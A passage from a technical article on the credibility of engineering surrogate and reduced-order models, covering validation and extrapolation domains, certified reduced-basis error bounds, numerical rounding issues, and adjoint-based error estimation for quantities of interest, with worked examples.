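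The model includes gravity and air resistance, and it takes the ball's radius and density as inputs. Its two uncertain parameters are the acceleration due to gravity, with a starting range of 8 to 12 m/s², and a friction constant, with a starting range of 0.2 to 2. Physicists know the acceleration due to gravity far more precisely, but the example treats it as unknown for illustration. Fitting the model to the twelve drops narrows both ranges. Each remaining pair of values gives a slightly different fall time for the softball, and the spread of these times is the stated uncertainty of the prediction.

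A narrow definition of the domain includes only the three tested balls, dropped from 10 to 60 m, so it excludes a softball even at 40 m. A liberal definition includes any ball whose radius and density fall inside the triangle (the convex hull) formed by the three tested balls. The softball falls inside, so an engineer could trust the prediction at 40 m, and arguably at 100 m too, because the triangle has no axis for height. With height as a third axis, the hull would stop at 60 m.

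Neither definition mentions the surface of the ball. Experience suggests that the friction constant depends on smoothness and speed, but the model uses one value for every drop. A softball can therefore be in the middle of the triangle and still have different air resistance from the balls around it. In the narrow definition, "basketball" covers both rubber and leather balls, which might not fall in the same time.

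The tests could easily miss this. By a rough calculation, a ball with a terminal velocity of 29 m/s, about right for a softball, takes 5.42 seconds to fall 100 m, or 4.96 seconds if a different surface halves the friction constant. From 40 m the times are 3.08 and 2.97 seconds, a difference about as large as the scatter in the timings.

The example also lacks separate validation data, because the engineers used all twelve drops to fit the two parameters. The drops therefore define what Jakeman and colleagues call a calibration domain. The engineers could have fitted the model to the bowling ball and the baseball, then tested it by predicting the basketball's times.

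In 2012 the National Research Council found that most practitioners recognised that "nearness" between tests and predictions matters, but that defining it with mathematical rigour was an unsolved problem. It also concluded that simply declaring a model "validated" cannot be justified. A proper statement specifies the quantity of interest, the accuracy and the domain. For the balls, it might be that the model predicts drop times to within 0.2 seconds for these three balls, with the surfaces they had, when dropped from 10 to 60 m.

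### Why physics can carry a model further

The argument for trusting the softball prediction at 100 m depends on the physics in the model. *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation* (Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano, 2007) distinguishes models by how much physics they contain. A fully empirical model is a statistical fit to experimental data. A semi-empirical model conserves mass, momentum and energy on a coarse scale but relies heavily on fitted parameters. A physics-based model solves the conservation equations at scales much smaller than the system itself.

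They argue that engineers should not use a fully empirical model beyond the range of its data, because such a model rests entirely on its fit to those data. They accept extrapolation from a physics-based model if it relies on well-understood and well-accepted principles. For example, energy is conserved in a fall of 100 m just as it is in a fall of 60 m.

A second model in the ball-drop example makes the contrast concrete. It ignores air resistance and instead adds a correction to the drop time that is proportional to the height. To see what happens beyond the tower, take the ball with a terminal velocity $v_t$ of 29 m/s. If drag grows with the square of speed, the time to fall a height $h$ is

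$$t=\frac{v_t}{g}\,\operatorname{arcosh}\left(e^{gh/v_t^2}\right)$$

If we treat these times as the truth, the correction that best fits the values at 20, 40 and 60 m is 0.0064 seconds per metre.

| Height (m) | Time with drag (s) | Gravity plus fitted correction (s) | Difference (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.10 | 2.15 | +0.05 |
| 40 | 3.08 | 3.11 | +0.03 |
| 60 | 3.92 | 3.88 | −0.04 |
| 100 | 5.42 | 5.15 | −0.27 |
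| 300 | 12.39 | 9.74 | −2.66 |

Up to 60 m, the two models' predictions differ by at most half of the timing scatter, so a few drops could hardly be enough to distinguish them. Above the tower's height, the predictions diverge quickly because a ball in the corrected model never reaches terminal velocity.

Physics-based models often contain empirical parts. The drag model has a fitted friction constant, and if that constant changes at higher speeds, extrapolating to those speeds fails. A model may also lack a process that hardly mattered in the tests but dominates in use. The National Research Council gives the example of a system that undergoes a phase change, such as boiling, which its model doesn't include.

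A surrogate such as a polynomial, a Gaussian process or a neural network is still a fit to data, even though the data come from a physics-based simulation. An engineer may therefore have sound reasons to run the simulation outside the tested range but none to run the surrogate there. A reduced-order model in the strict sense is between the two. It still solves the original equations, but it does so by combining stored solutions, which may contain nothing that resembles a shock wave or a buckled panel.

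### How much uncertainty to add

According to Oberkampf and colleagues, an engineer predicting at new conditions should combine uncertainties from several sources. These include the model's inputs, the validation data, the environment (the system might already be damaged, for example), and the interpolation or extrapolation itself.

One way to estimate that contribution is to fit a trend to the measured errors and extend it. Suppose engineers test the heat exchanger from the previous section at flow rates of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 litres per second. The model's errors follow a straight line from −0.6 °C to −1.0 °C, with a scatter $s$ of 0.2 °C around it. Standard regression theory gives a 95% interval for the error at any flow rate $x$, and its half-width is

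$$3.18\,s\,\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{5}+\frac{(x-3)^2}{10}}$$

The factor of 3.18 allows for having only five tests. The half-width is 0.7 °C in the middle of the range, 0.8 °C at 5 litres per second and 1.2 °C at 8 litres per second.

If the prediction must be accurate to within 2 °C, the model qualifies at 5 litres per second, where the interval runs from −1.8 to −0.2 °C. At 8 litres per second the interval runs from −2.5 to −0.1 °C, so the model fails. The interval crosses the limit just below 6 litres per second, so the engineer could restrict the model to lower flow rates. Oberkampf and colleagues count such a restriction as one of two ways to meet an accuracy requirement. The other is for the error to be small enough over the whole intended range.

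The formula assumes that the errors keep following the same linear trend. If the flow turns turbulent at 5.5 litres per second, the interval at 5.8 may be badly wrong, and the five tests would not reveal this. The added uncertainty accounts for not knowing the trend's exact slope and level, but the engineer needs a physical argument to show that the trend continues.

### What happens with many parameters

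An engineer can draw the validation domain on paper when the model has one or two inputs, such as one flow rate or two properties of a ball. Many surrogates have ten or more inputs, which makes the domain's geometry much less helpful.

If each of $d$ parameters is scaled to run from 0 to 1, their ranges form a cube. The points at least 0.05 from every face fill a smaller cube with sides of 0.9, so the share of the volume within 0.05 of a face is $1-0.9^d$. This is 19% with 2 parameters, 65% with 10 and over 99% with 50. With 50 parameters, almost every condition is therefore close to the limit of at least one parameter, where a surrogate has training data on only one side.

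The convex hull has the opposite problem, because it can leave out most of the cube formed by the parameter ranges. If engineers test each of $d$ parameters at its two extremes while holding the others at their middle values, the hull of these $2d$ tests fills only $1/d!$ of the cube. That is half the cube with 2 parameters, but less than a three-millionth with 10. Filling the cube would require testing every corner, which takes 1,024 tests with 10 parameters and more than $10^{15}$ with 50.

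Distances also become less informative. Two random points in the cube are typically about $\sqrt{d/6}$ apart, or 2.9 with 50 parameters, and about 95% of pairs are between 2.4 and 3.4 apart. Unless the tests cluster around the intended use, almost every new condition is about equally far from all of them.

Engineers reduce the number of dimensions where the physics allows it. The Reynolds number, for example, combines a flow's speed, size, density and viscosity into one number that largely determines how the flow behaves. Two tests with the same Reynolds number can therefore produce similar flows, even if one uses a small model in fast air and the other a large wing in slow air.

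### An aerofoil surrogate near the edge of its range

Kirsch, Rider and Fathi (2024), in *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model Predictions on NACA 0012 Airfoil*, studied a surrogate with two inputs, the Reynolds number and the angle at which a standard wing section meets the air. They ran a flow simulation at Reynolds numbers of 2, 6 and 8.95 million and angles from −10° to 10°, and trained a neural network to reproduce the lift and drag coefficients. They ended the domain at 10°, shortly before the conditions in which a wing loses lift, because beyond that angle the flow comes close to separating from the wing, which makes the lift highly nonlinear. Some of their simulations near 15° also failed to converge.

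When the network was repeatedly trained on nine tenths of the simulated data and tested on the rest, its root-mean-square error was 0.00057 for the lift coefficient and 0.00022 for drag. Its error against wind-tunnel measurements was far larger, though below 20% over most of the range. The main exceptions were lift values near 0°, where lift is so small that a minor error becomes a large percentage. The network's errors closely followed those of the simulation, so most of the error came from the simulation.

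Kirsch and colleagues also compared the network with measurements at a Reynolds number of 4 million, which they had not simulated. It was about as accurate there as at the Reynolds numbers they had simulated. They expect similar accuracy for any prediction between training points, but one intermediate value in a smooth flow is weak evidence for that. If the lift changed abruptly between two training points, the network could miss the change entirely.

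At the edges of the range, the uncertainty was higher and the network performed worse. Some of this comes from the reference model, whose grid convergence index was also generally highest at the extreme angles, where the flow is more complex. The study therefore doesn't show how much accuracy the surrogate itself loses near an edge. *Wholistic Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model in an Aerodynamics Application*, a follow-up by the same researchers, added the Mach number as a third input and compared performance near the edges with performance further inside. It also fitted a regression to the validation errors and tested it on held-out points, much like the trend for the heat exchanger.

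The training range in the 2024 study was wider than the validation domain. The wind-tunnel data used for validation covered only −4° to 10°, so between −10° and −4° the researchers could compare the network only with the simulation. Because the wing section is symmetric, reversing the angle should reverse the lift and leave the drag unchanged, so measurements at 8° are also some evidence about −8°. This argument works for a simulation that respects the symmetry, but a trained network may not respect it.

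### Testing the individual case

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, tested for mirror symmetry in a neural network that predicts the flow past a cylinder. Mirroring the input should mirror the predicted flow, so the test needs no correct answer for comparison. The network clearly failed the test, even though its median error over a single time step was about 2% on familiar data.

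However, a surrogate may fail this kind of test because the test itself is unsuitable. Li and colleagues accept a check only if it has a physical or software basis, its preconditions hold, the boundary conditions still make sense after the change, and the tolerance exceeds the numerical error of the measurement. They treated the mirror test as a stress test because the cylinder problem met the conditions only approximately. For high-speed airflow past an aerofoil, they rejected a check that assumes constant density, because the air compresses. Their method determines only whether a physical check applies to a case, not whether the surrogate is reliable there.

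*Instrumented data for causal scientific machine learning* (Wilke, 2026) treats reliability as a spectrum that depends on where a case lies relative to a "validation envelope", but it is a proposal and doesn't measure how reliability falls off outside the envelope. *NeuralFoil* (2025), another aerofoil surrogate, includes an estimate of its own trustworthiness. Li and colleagues also describe programs that combine a learned component with a conventional solver and check during the run whether the learned part can be trusted. Some of these programs use the residual, the amount left over when the approximate solution is put back into the original equations.

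A program can calculate a residual at any condition, however far from the tests, so using one does not require a definition of nearness. But the residual only measures how well the surrogate satisfies the equations. If the equations leave out the effect of the ball's surface, the residual can be zero and the predicted drop time still wrong.

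## Computable error bounds for reduced-order models

A residual measures how badly an approximate solution violates the equations, which differs from the solution's error. Suppose the forces in a simulated beam are out of balance by one newton. If the beam is stiff, the computed deflection is almost right, but if it is flimsy, the deflection could be far off. The stability constant measures this stiffness, and dividing the residual by it gives an error bound. In the reduced basis method, engineers use such bounds to choose which runs of the reference model to store and to guarantee a limit on the error in every answer from the reduced-order model.

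### Projecting the equations onto stored solutions

On a mesh, a linear reference model becomes a system of equations, $A(\mu)\,u=b$. The vector $u$ holds the unknowns, such as the temperature at each mesh point, and $b$ holds the loads or heat sources. The matrix $A$ depends on parameters $\mu$, such as the conductivity of each component. A fine mesh can have a million unknowns.

The solutions stored at a few parameter values form the columns of a matrix $V$, and the reduced solution at a new value is a weighted sum of them, $\hat u=Vc$. Usually no set of weights satisfies all million equations, so the method picks the weights that make the residual $r=b-A\hat u$ perpendicular to every stored solution. This step, called Galerkin projection, leaves one equation per weight:

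$$V^{\top}A(\mu)V\,c=V^{\top}b$$

A system with only two unknowns is enough to show the whole calculation:

$$A(m)=\begin{pmatrix}2+m&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad b=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

At $m=0$ the solution is (1, 1). This is the only basis vector, so every reduced solution has two equal entries. At $m=1$ the projected equation is $3c=2$, which gives the reduced solution (0.667, 0.667). Multiplying it by $A$ gives (1.333, 0.667) instead of the right-hand side (1, 1), so the residual is (−0.333, 0.333), with a length of 0.471. The projection requires only that the residual be perpendicular to (1, 1).

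### From the residual to a bound

Let $e=u-\hat u$ be the error, meaning the difference from the reference model's solution. Since $Au=b$, multiplying the error by $A$ gives the residual, $Ae=r$. The matrix is coercive if some positive constant $\alpha$ satisfies $e^{\top}Ae\ge\alpha\|e\|^2$ for every vector $e$. For a symmetric matrix, the largest such constant is the smallest eigenvalue. It follows that

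$$\alpha\|e\|^2\le e^{\top}Ae=e^{\top}r\le\|e\|\,\|r\|$$

where the last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Dividing by $\alpha\|e\|$ gives the bound:

$$\|e\|\le\frac{\|r\|}{\alpha}\le\frac{\|r\|}{\alpha_{\text{LB}}}$$

Here $\alpha_{\text{LB}}$ is a known positive lower bound on $\alpha$. Underestimating $\alpha$ only loosens the error bound, but the error bound can fail if $\alpha_{\text{LB}}$ exceeds $\alpha$.

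In the example, the eigenvalues of $A$ are 1 and 3 at $m=0$, and raising $m$ can't lower the smaller one. So 1 is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue for every $m\ge0$, and using it gives an error bound of 0.471 at $m=1$. The exact solution there is (0.6, 0.8), so the true error is 0.149. The effectivity, which is the ratio of the error bound to the true error, is about 3.2. Using the exact smallest eigenvalue at $m=1$, which is 1.382, would lower the error bound to 0.341 and the effectivity to 2.3.

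The effectivity also has an upper bound of $\sigma_{\max}/\alpha_{\text{LB}}$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value of $A$, because $r=Ae$ implies $\|r\| \le \sigma_{\max}\|e\|$. In the example, this bound is 3.6.

*A robust error estimator and a residual-free error indicator for reduced basis methods* (Chen, Jiang and Narayan, 2017) gives the same derivation for partial differential equations. For these equations, the error norm usually includes gradients as well as values, and a matching dual norm measures the residual. The bound applies to the error of the whole solution, and a sharp bound on a single output takes further steps. For systems that aren't coercive, including those for sound waves, the inf-sup constant replaces $\alpha$. In the matrix setting, this constant is the smallest singular value of $A$.

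Finding a safe lower bound on the constant is often the hardest part, but occasionally one follows from the physics. *Data-driven reduced-order models for the radiative transfer equation* (2026) deals with radiation passing through a material that absorbs and scatters it. If $\kappa$ is the largest fraction of these interactions that are scattering at any point in the material, the error lies between $\|r\|/(1+\kappa)$ and $\|r\|/(1-\kappa)$, and engineers can read $\kappa$ directly from the material data. The upper bound can still be loose, with an effectivity of up to 3 if scattering accounts for half of the interactions and up to 199 if it accounts for 99%.

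Most problems have no such formula. *A Tree-Based Localized Reduced Basis Method for Parametrized Parabolic PDEs* (2026) uses the successive constraint method, in which the engineer solves eigenvalue problems at selected parameter values in advance and then a small optimisation problem for each new value. *Convergence analysis for a tree-based nonlinear reduced basis method* (2025) assumes that an easily computable lower bound exists. The guarantee depends on this bound, so an auditor would want to see how the engineer obtained it.

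### Why the bound is cheap to compute

The residual contains only $A$, $b$ and the reduced solution, so calculating it doesn't require the reference model's solution at the new parameter value. Done directly, though, the calculation still involves vectors with a million entries. The fast version needs affine dependence, which means that $A$ is a sum of fixed matrices multiplied by functions of the parameters. In the example, $A(m)=A_0+mA_1$, where $A_0$ is the matrix at $m=0$ and $A_1$ has a 1 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. With $v$ as the basis vector, the squared residual is

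$$\|r\|^2=\|b\|^2-2c\,(b\cdot A_0v+m\,b\cdot A_1v)+c^2\left(\|A_0v\|^2+2m\,A_0v\cdot A_1v+m^2\|A_1v\|^2\right)$$

$$=2-2c(2+m)+c^2(2+2m+m^2)$$

None of the six products of vectors depends on $m$, so the engineer computes them once, in the offline stage. In the online stage, a new value of $m$ requires only the weight $c$ and a little arithmetic. At $m=1$, with $c=2/3$, the result is $2-4+2.222=0.222$, and its square root is 0.471, as before.

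The number of stored products depends on the number of basis vectors and matrices, not on the mesh size. With 20 basis vectors and four matrices, the engineer stores the 6,561 products of 81 vectors with one another. The online stage therefore takes the same amount of computation for a mesh of ten thousand points as for one of ten million.

### Choosing which solutions to store

The greedy algorithm uses this quickly computed bound to decide where to run the reference model next. The engineer picks a large but finite training set of parameter values, runs the reference model at one of them, and computes the reduced solution and its bound at all the others. The engineer then runs the reference model at the value with the largest bound, adds the resulting solution to the basis, and repeats the cycle until every bound in the training set is below a chosen tolerance.

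For the two-by-two example, take a training set of $m=0$, 1, 2 and 4:

| $m$ | Reduced solution | Exact solution | Bound | True error | Effectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | (0.667, 0.667) | (0.600, 0.800) | 0.471 | 0.149 | 3.2 |
| 2 | (0.500, 0.500) | (0.429, 0.714) | 0.707 | 0.226 | 3.1 |
| 4 | (0.333, 0.333) | (0.273, 0.636) | 0.943 | 0.309 | 3.1 |

The algorithm uses only the column of bounds. It picks $m=4$ and adds (0.273, 0.636) to the basis. Two vectors that point in different directions span the whole plane, so the reduced model is now exact and the search ends. In a real problem, a few dozen solutions must approximate a space with thousands or millions of dimensions.

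The search covers only the training set. Jiang, Chen and Narayan (2017) note in *Offline-Enhanced Reduced Basis Method through adaptive construction of the Surrogate Parameter Domain* that the computation required grows in proportion to the size of that set. According to Nguyen (2024) in *Generative Reduced Basis Method*, the size grows exponentially with the number of parameters. A sparser set can miss a region where the solution changes sharply.

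The bound remains valid despite such gaps because the engineer recomputes it for each query. At $m=10$, far outside the training set, the model with one basis vector has a true error of 0.40 and a bound of 1.18. The bound is correct but twice the length of the exact solution, so the engineer knows to run the reference model instead. A polynomial or a neural network would return a number for the same query without any warning.

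Engineers can also check for gaps by computing the bound at new random parameter values. If the bound exceeds the tolerance over at least a fraction $p$ of the parameter range, the chance that $n$ random values all miss that region is at most $e^{-pn}$. With 10,000 values and a region covering 0.1% of the range, the chance is at most about 1 in 22,000.

Sometimes no small basis is accurate enough. For a rapidly oscillating function whose frequency depends on a parameter, Nguyen found that increasing the number of stored solutions from 4 to 14 reduced the worst error only from 0.45 to 0.065. Adding basis vectors generated by nonlinear transformations of the same 14 solutions reduced it to below 10⁻⁶. Moving shock waves cause similar difficulty, because a weighted sum of solutions with shocks at two positions has a weak shock at each position instead of one strong shock in between.

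When nobody can derive an error bound, an engineer can still use a weaker indicator to choose which solutions to store. Chen and colleagues propose adding up the absolute values of the weights on the stored solutions. Large weights that nearly cancel suggest that the basis fits poorly. In their tests, this indicator selected solutions about as well as the standard bound did. But the link between the indicator and the error involves a constant that they can't compute, so the indicator can't certify the result.

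Klein and Ohlberger (2025), in *Multi-fidelity Learning of Reduced Order Models for Parabolic PDE Constrained Optimization*, use the bound to monitor a learned model. Their system for optimising designs combines a machine-learning model, a reduced basis model and the full reference model. The residual bound holds for any weighted combination of the stored solutions, so it also applies when the learned model predicts the weights. The error bounds determine when the learned and reduced basis models need updating. This works because the equations are available and the learned model's output stays within the reduced space. Most learned surrogates don't meet both conditions.

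### How tight the bounds are in practice

A loose bound can lead an engineer to reject a safe design. Suppose a reduced model predicts a stress of 380 MPa where the limit is 400 MPa, and its true error is 4 MPa. With an effectivity of 3, the bound is 12 MPa and the part passes the check. With an effectivity of 10, the bound is 40 MPa and the part fails the check, although the prediction is equally accurate. *A posteriori error analysis, Pod-Deim reduced order geometrically parametrized models and unfitted FEMs* (2026) describes an effectivity between 1 and a small constant as ideal. It also warns that a reliable but loose bound can make the greedy algorithm add unnecessary basis vectors.

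In *A numerically stable a posteriori error estimator for reduced basis approximations of elliptic equations*, Buhr, Engwer and colleagues (2014) measured effectivities on a "thermal block", a heated square made of four smaller squares with conductivities between 0.1 and 1. The reference model had 500,000 triangles. At 20 random combinations of conductivities, and for bases of 10 to 35 vectors, the bound was between 2.0 and 4.8 times the true error. These effectivities are low partly because the conductivities differ by at most a factor of 10, which limits the effectivity to about 10 if the norm measures gradients. With conductivities of 0.01 and 100 in the same block, the limit would be 10,000.

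For problems that change over time, *A reduced basis method for parabolic PDEs based on a space-time least squares formulation* (2026) reports effectivities in a similar range to earlier work, but measures the error in a stricter norm. The error and its bound both fall exponentially as the basis grows. These results come from academic test problems under good conditions, so they don't show what a manufacturer should expect from a model of a whole engine.

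### Small stability constants and rounding

The bound's looseness comes from the gap between the largest and smallest singular values. A small stability constant alone doesn't make the bound loose, since with a single unknown the bound equals the true error however small the constant is. But a small constant does magnify the residual, as happens near a resonance, where a tiny force produces a large vibration and a tiny residual can mean a large error.

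It also magnifies rounding errors. At $m=0$ in the example, the formula for the squared residual gives $2-4+2$, which is exactly zero, but a computer that works to about 16 digits can leave a remainder of around $10^{-16}$ when it subtracts numbers like these. Taking the square root turns this into an error of $10^{-8}$ in the residual, and dividing by a constant of $10^{-6}$ increases the error to 0.01.

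In *Accurate and efficient evaluation of the a posteriori error estimator in the reduced basis method*, Casenave, Ern and Lelièvre (2018) modelled sound scattered by a sphere. The stability constant was about $10^{-6}$, and the standard formula couldn't give an error bound below about $10^{-4}$, even though the reduced model's sound field, with ten stored solutions, matched the reference model's to within $10^{-15}$. They also warn that in single precision, which some industrial programs use for speed, the formula can't give a bound below $10^{-4}$ even when the constant is around 1.

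Casenave and colleagues' remedy uses the fact that the squared residual is a fixed weighted sum of products of the parameter functions and basis weights. They calculate the residual accurately at a few parameter values, which they select using the empirical interpolation method. For a new value, they use the same method to express its list of products as a combination of the lists at the selected values, then combine the stored residuals in the same proportions. With 14 selected values, the new formula was usable down to $5\times10^{-8}$ and needed 14 large offline calculations, compared with 16 for the standard formula. The combination is only approximate, though, and they acknowledge that its interpolation error doesn't translate directly into a limit on the error in the bound, so strictly the formula gives a very accurate estimate of a bound.

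Buhr and colleagues avoid the approximation by subtracting before squaring. They express all the stored vectors in a common set of perpendicular coordinates, so that the online stage can compute each component of the residual and then add up the squares. The online cost grows at the same rate as before. On the thermal block, the two ways of calculating the same bound gave very different effectivities:

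| Basis vectors | Effectivity, standard formula | Effectivity, perpendicular coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 to 4.8 | 2.0 to 4.8 |
| 20 | 2.2 to 5.6 | 2.1 to 4.5 |
| 25 | 24 to 1,000 | 2.6 to 4.8 |
| 30 | 53,000 to 320,000 | 2.2 to 4.3 |
| 35 | 1.1 to 2.1 million | 2.2 to 4.2 |

The standard formula became unreliable once the relative error reached about $10^{-7}$, far below anything a certification authority would require. Rounding is therefore mostly a minor problem for a well-behaved problem in double precision, but it can also make the greedy algorithm choose worse solutions to store. When Buhr and colleagues used the standard formula to choose them, the final basis was ten thousand times less accurate than the one chosen with the stable formula.

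### Changes over time

In a simulation that advances in time steps, each step starts from the previous step's slightly wrong result. For heat conduction and similar linear problems, this does little harm because the errors decay. Klein and Ohlberger's bound for such problems has the same form as the bound for a single system, with sums over the time steps:

$$\left(\Delta t\sum_k\|e^k\|^2\right)^{1/2}\le\frac{1}{\alpha_{\text{LB}}}\left(\Delta t\sum_k\|r^k\|^2\right)^{1/2}$$

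Nonlinear problems can amplify the errors instead. If each step may enlarge the inherited error by 1%, a bound must include a factor of about 21,000 after 1,000 steps, even if the real errors partly cancel. According to *Space-time least-squares Petrov-Galerkin projection for nonlinear model reduction* (2017), the bounds for nonlinear models that reduce only the spatial unknowns grow exponentially with time. The paper's method treats the whole time history as one unknown and reduces space and time together. The constant in its bound on the error over the whole history then grows only linearly with time.

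A better derivation can also tighten the bound. *Certified reduced-basis solutions of viscous Burgers equation parametrized by initial and boundary values* (2010) compares a new bound with an earlier one on a standard one-dimensional test problem for fluid flow. Over 100 random viscosities, the average bound fell from 0.0041 to 0.00076 and the largest from 0.25 to 0.02.

### Nonlinear equations and approximated terms

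For a nonlinear equation, the error no longer satisfies $Ae=r$, and there may be no solution near the approximate one. *Hierarchical model reduction of nonlinear partial differential equations* (2014) uses the Brezzi–Rappaz–Raviart theory, which provides a bound only if a computed indicator $\tau$ is below 1. In a common form of the theory, $\tau=2L\|r\|/\beta^2$, where $\beta$ is the stability constant of the equation linearised at the approximate solution and $L$ limits how fast that linearisation changes. If $\tau$ is below 1, a solution exists and the error is at most

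$$\frac{\beta}{L}\left(1-\sqrt{1-\tau}\right)$$

The equation $u^2=s$ illustrates this. If the approximate solution is 1, then $\beta=2$, $L=2$ and the indicator is $\tau=|s-1|$. For $s=1.5$ the indicator is 0.5, and the bound is 0.29 against a true error of 0.22. For $s=-0.5$ the indicator is 1.5, and there is no real solution. For $s=3$ the indicator is 2 and the theory gives no bound, although there is a solution at 1.73. An engineer may therefore have to make a nonlinear reduced model quite accurate before getting any certificate, and the rounding floor can make this seriously difficult.

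Affine dependence can fail even in a linear problem. For example, if the conductivity at position $x$ is $e^{mx}$, no finite sum of fixed matrices reproduces $A(m)$ exactly. Engineers then approximate the matrix by such a sum, usually with the empirical interpolation method. An accurate approximation may require many terms, and with 50 terms and 100 basis vectors, the standard formula needs about 25 million stored products.

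Casenave and colleagues point out that the standard fast formula for the error bound ignores the approximation, so it bounds the error in solving slightly different equations. The 2014 paper on nonlinear problems includes the error from approximating the nonlinear term in its bound. A reviewer should check whether a certificate for a non-affine or nonlinear model also includes the approximation error.

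### What the bound leaves out

Papers on reduced basis methods call the reference model's solution the "truth". This name is misleading in certification because the standard bound covers only the difference between the reduced solution and the reference solution. If the reference model's mesh is too coarse, the reduced model can closely match a wrong solution and have a tiny error bound. Nguyen states the usual assumption that the reference solution is indistinguishable from the exact one at the accuracy of interest.

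In *Non-Intrusive Least-Squares Reduced Basis Methods*, Zhang (2026) removes the need for that assumption in some linear problems. The method rewrites the differential equation as a system of simpler equations with an extra unknown, the flux, and calculates the residual of the original equations exactly instead of the residual on a mesh. The size of this residual equals the error measured against the exact solution, in a norm that the equations define. In the two-by-two example, this corresponds to reporting 0.471 as the length of $Ae$, without dividing by a stability constant.

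Zhang tested the method on heat carried through a square by a flow, with conductivities from 0.01 to 100 in each half. The algorithm refined the mesh where necessary and stopped at 28 stored solutions, with a largest error of 2.6%. The errors from the mesh and the reduction were similar in size, so a standard bound would have covered only part of the total. When Zhang took the stored solutions from a conventional solver on a fixed grid, the algorithm stopped with a largest error of 21%. A standard bound would not have included the solver's error, which reached 12% at one of the selected parameter values.

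The problem with this certificate is its norm. For a flow with a sharp jump across the square, the certified relative error was below 0.3% at ten test values, while the ordinary root-mean-square error was between 3% and 9%. To bound the ordinary error, an engineer must again divide by a stability constant, where one exists, and accept a looser bound.

Neither kind of bound is evidence that the equations describe the real system. In the earlier bracket example, the surrogate predicted a stress of 186 MPa and the reference model 190 MPa. A bound with an effectivity of 3 would be 12 MPa. It would correctly guarantee that the reference model's stress is at most 198 MPa, but the real stress was 200 MPa.

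## Estimating the error in the quantity that matters

The bounds in the previous section limit the error of a whole solution, but a certification decision usually depends on one number, such as the stress at a bolt hole. The two errors can be very different. For example, a root-mean-square stress error of 0.1 MPa over a million mesh points allows an error of 100 MPa at one point.

A reduced solution can also be wrong and still give the exact quantity of interest. In the two-by-two example at $m=1$, the reduced solution is (0.667, 0.667) and the exact one is (0.6, 0.8), an error of 0.149. But if the quantity of interest is twice the first component plus the second, both solutions give exactly 2.

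Roland Becker and Rolf Rannacher argued in *An optimal control approach to a posteriori error estimation* (2001) that in most applications the error of the whole solution gives no useful bound on the quantities of physical interest. The paper surveys their approach, which multiplies each local residual by a weight that measures its effect on the chosen output. Engineers call this goal-oriented error estimation.

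### The adjoint identity

Suppose the output is a weighted sum of the unknowns, $q\cdot u$. For the second component of the two-by-two example, the weights are $q=(0,1)$. The adjoint solution $z$ solves a companion problem with the transposed matrix, $A^{\top}z=q$. With $e$ for the error and $r$ for the residual, as before,

$$q\cdot u-q\cdot\hat u=q\cdot e=(A^{\top}z)\cdot e=z\cdot(Ae)=z\cdot r$$

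The output error therefore exactly equals the adjoint solution applied to the residual, with no stability constant to make the result less tight. This holds however the engineer obtained $\hat u$, since the derivation uses only $Ae=r$.

*An Introduction to Adjoints and Output Error Estimation in Computational Fluid Dynamics* (Kast, 2017) explains the adjoint through the inverse matrix. Since $u=A^{-1}b$, calculating an output that is one component of $u$ requires only one row of $A^{-1}$, and that row is the adjoint solution. Each entry is the amount the output changes when the corresponding equation is out of balance by one unit.

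At $m=1$ the adjoint for the second component is (0.2, 0.6), so an imbalance in the second equation changes that component three times as much as an equal imbalance in the first. The residual is (−0.333, 0.333). Multiplying the two entry by entry gives −0.067 and 0.200, which add up to 0.133, exactly the difference between the true output of 0.8 and the reduced model's 0.667.

In a flow simulation, the adjoint can be drawn as a map of sensitivity. Kast's map for the drag on an aerofoil has a sensitive streak that stretches upstream from the leading edge, because the flow carries any disturbance there onto the wing. In time-dependent simulations, the adjoint calculation runs backwards from the final moment, so for a nonlinear problem the program has to store the whole forward solution or recompute parts of it.

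### Correcting the output

Calculating the exact adjoint $z$ takes about as much work as solving a linear reference model, so engineers use an approximation $\hat z$. They add the error estimate $\hat z\cdot r$ to the output, which leaves an error of $(z-\hat z)\cdot r$.

The approximate adjoint leaves a residual of its own, $r_d=q-A^{\top}\hat z$. The argument from the previous section limits the adjoint's error to $\|r_d\|/\alpha_{\text{LB}}$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

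$$\left|\,q\cdot u-(q\cdot\hat u+\hat z\cdot r)\,\right|\le\frac{\|r\|\,\|r_d\|}{\alpha_{\text{LB}}}$$

Casenave and colleagues state this bound for the reduced basis method, where the engineer builds a second reduced basis from stored adjoint solutions. For the two-by-two example, suppose the only stored adjoint is the one from $m=0$, which is (0.333, 0.667). At $m=1$ it estimates an error of 0.111. Its own residual is (−0.333, 0), so the bound is 0.471 × 0.333 = 0.157. The table compares it with three alternatives:

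| Adjoint used at $m=1$ | Estimated error | Corrected output | Remaining error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.667 | 0.133 | 0.471 |
| (0.333, 0.333), from the model's own basis | 0 | 0.667 | 0.133 | 0.444 |
| (0.333, 0.667), from $m=0$ | 0.111 | 0.778 | 0.022 | 0.157 |
| (0.2, 0.6), exact | 0.133 | 0.800 | 0 | 0 |

With the adjoint from $m=0$, the correction removes five sixths of the error and the bound falls to a third of its original value. The bound is now about seven times the remaining error, so it is looser relative to the error than it was before the correction.

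Because the residual is perpendicular to every basis vector, an adjoint built from the same basis always gives an estimate of zero, as in the second row. An engineer who looked only at the estimate would conclude that the output had no error, but the bound of 0.444 shows that the adjoint is poor. The same problem occurs on a mesh, so engineers compute the adjoint on a finer mesh, with higher-order polynomials, or from a separate basis.

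The bound contains a product of two residuals, so if better bases make both residuals ten times smaller, the bound becomes a hundred times smaller. *Multigoal-oriented adaptive finite element method with convergence rates* (2026) describes this effect as a rough doubling of the rate of convergence. In *Goal-Oriented Error Estimation for Least-Squares Finite Element Methods*, Wu and Zhang (2026) derive two corrected outputs with computable bounds of this kind, using error identities that don't rely on Galerkin orthogonality.

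### Refining the mesh where the output is sensitive

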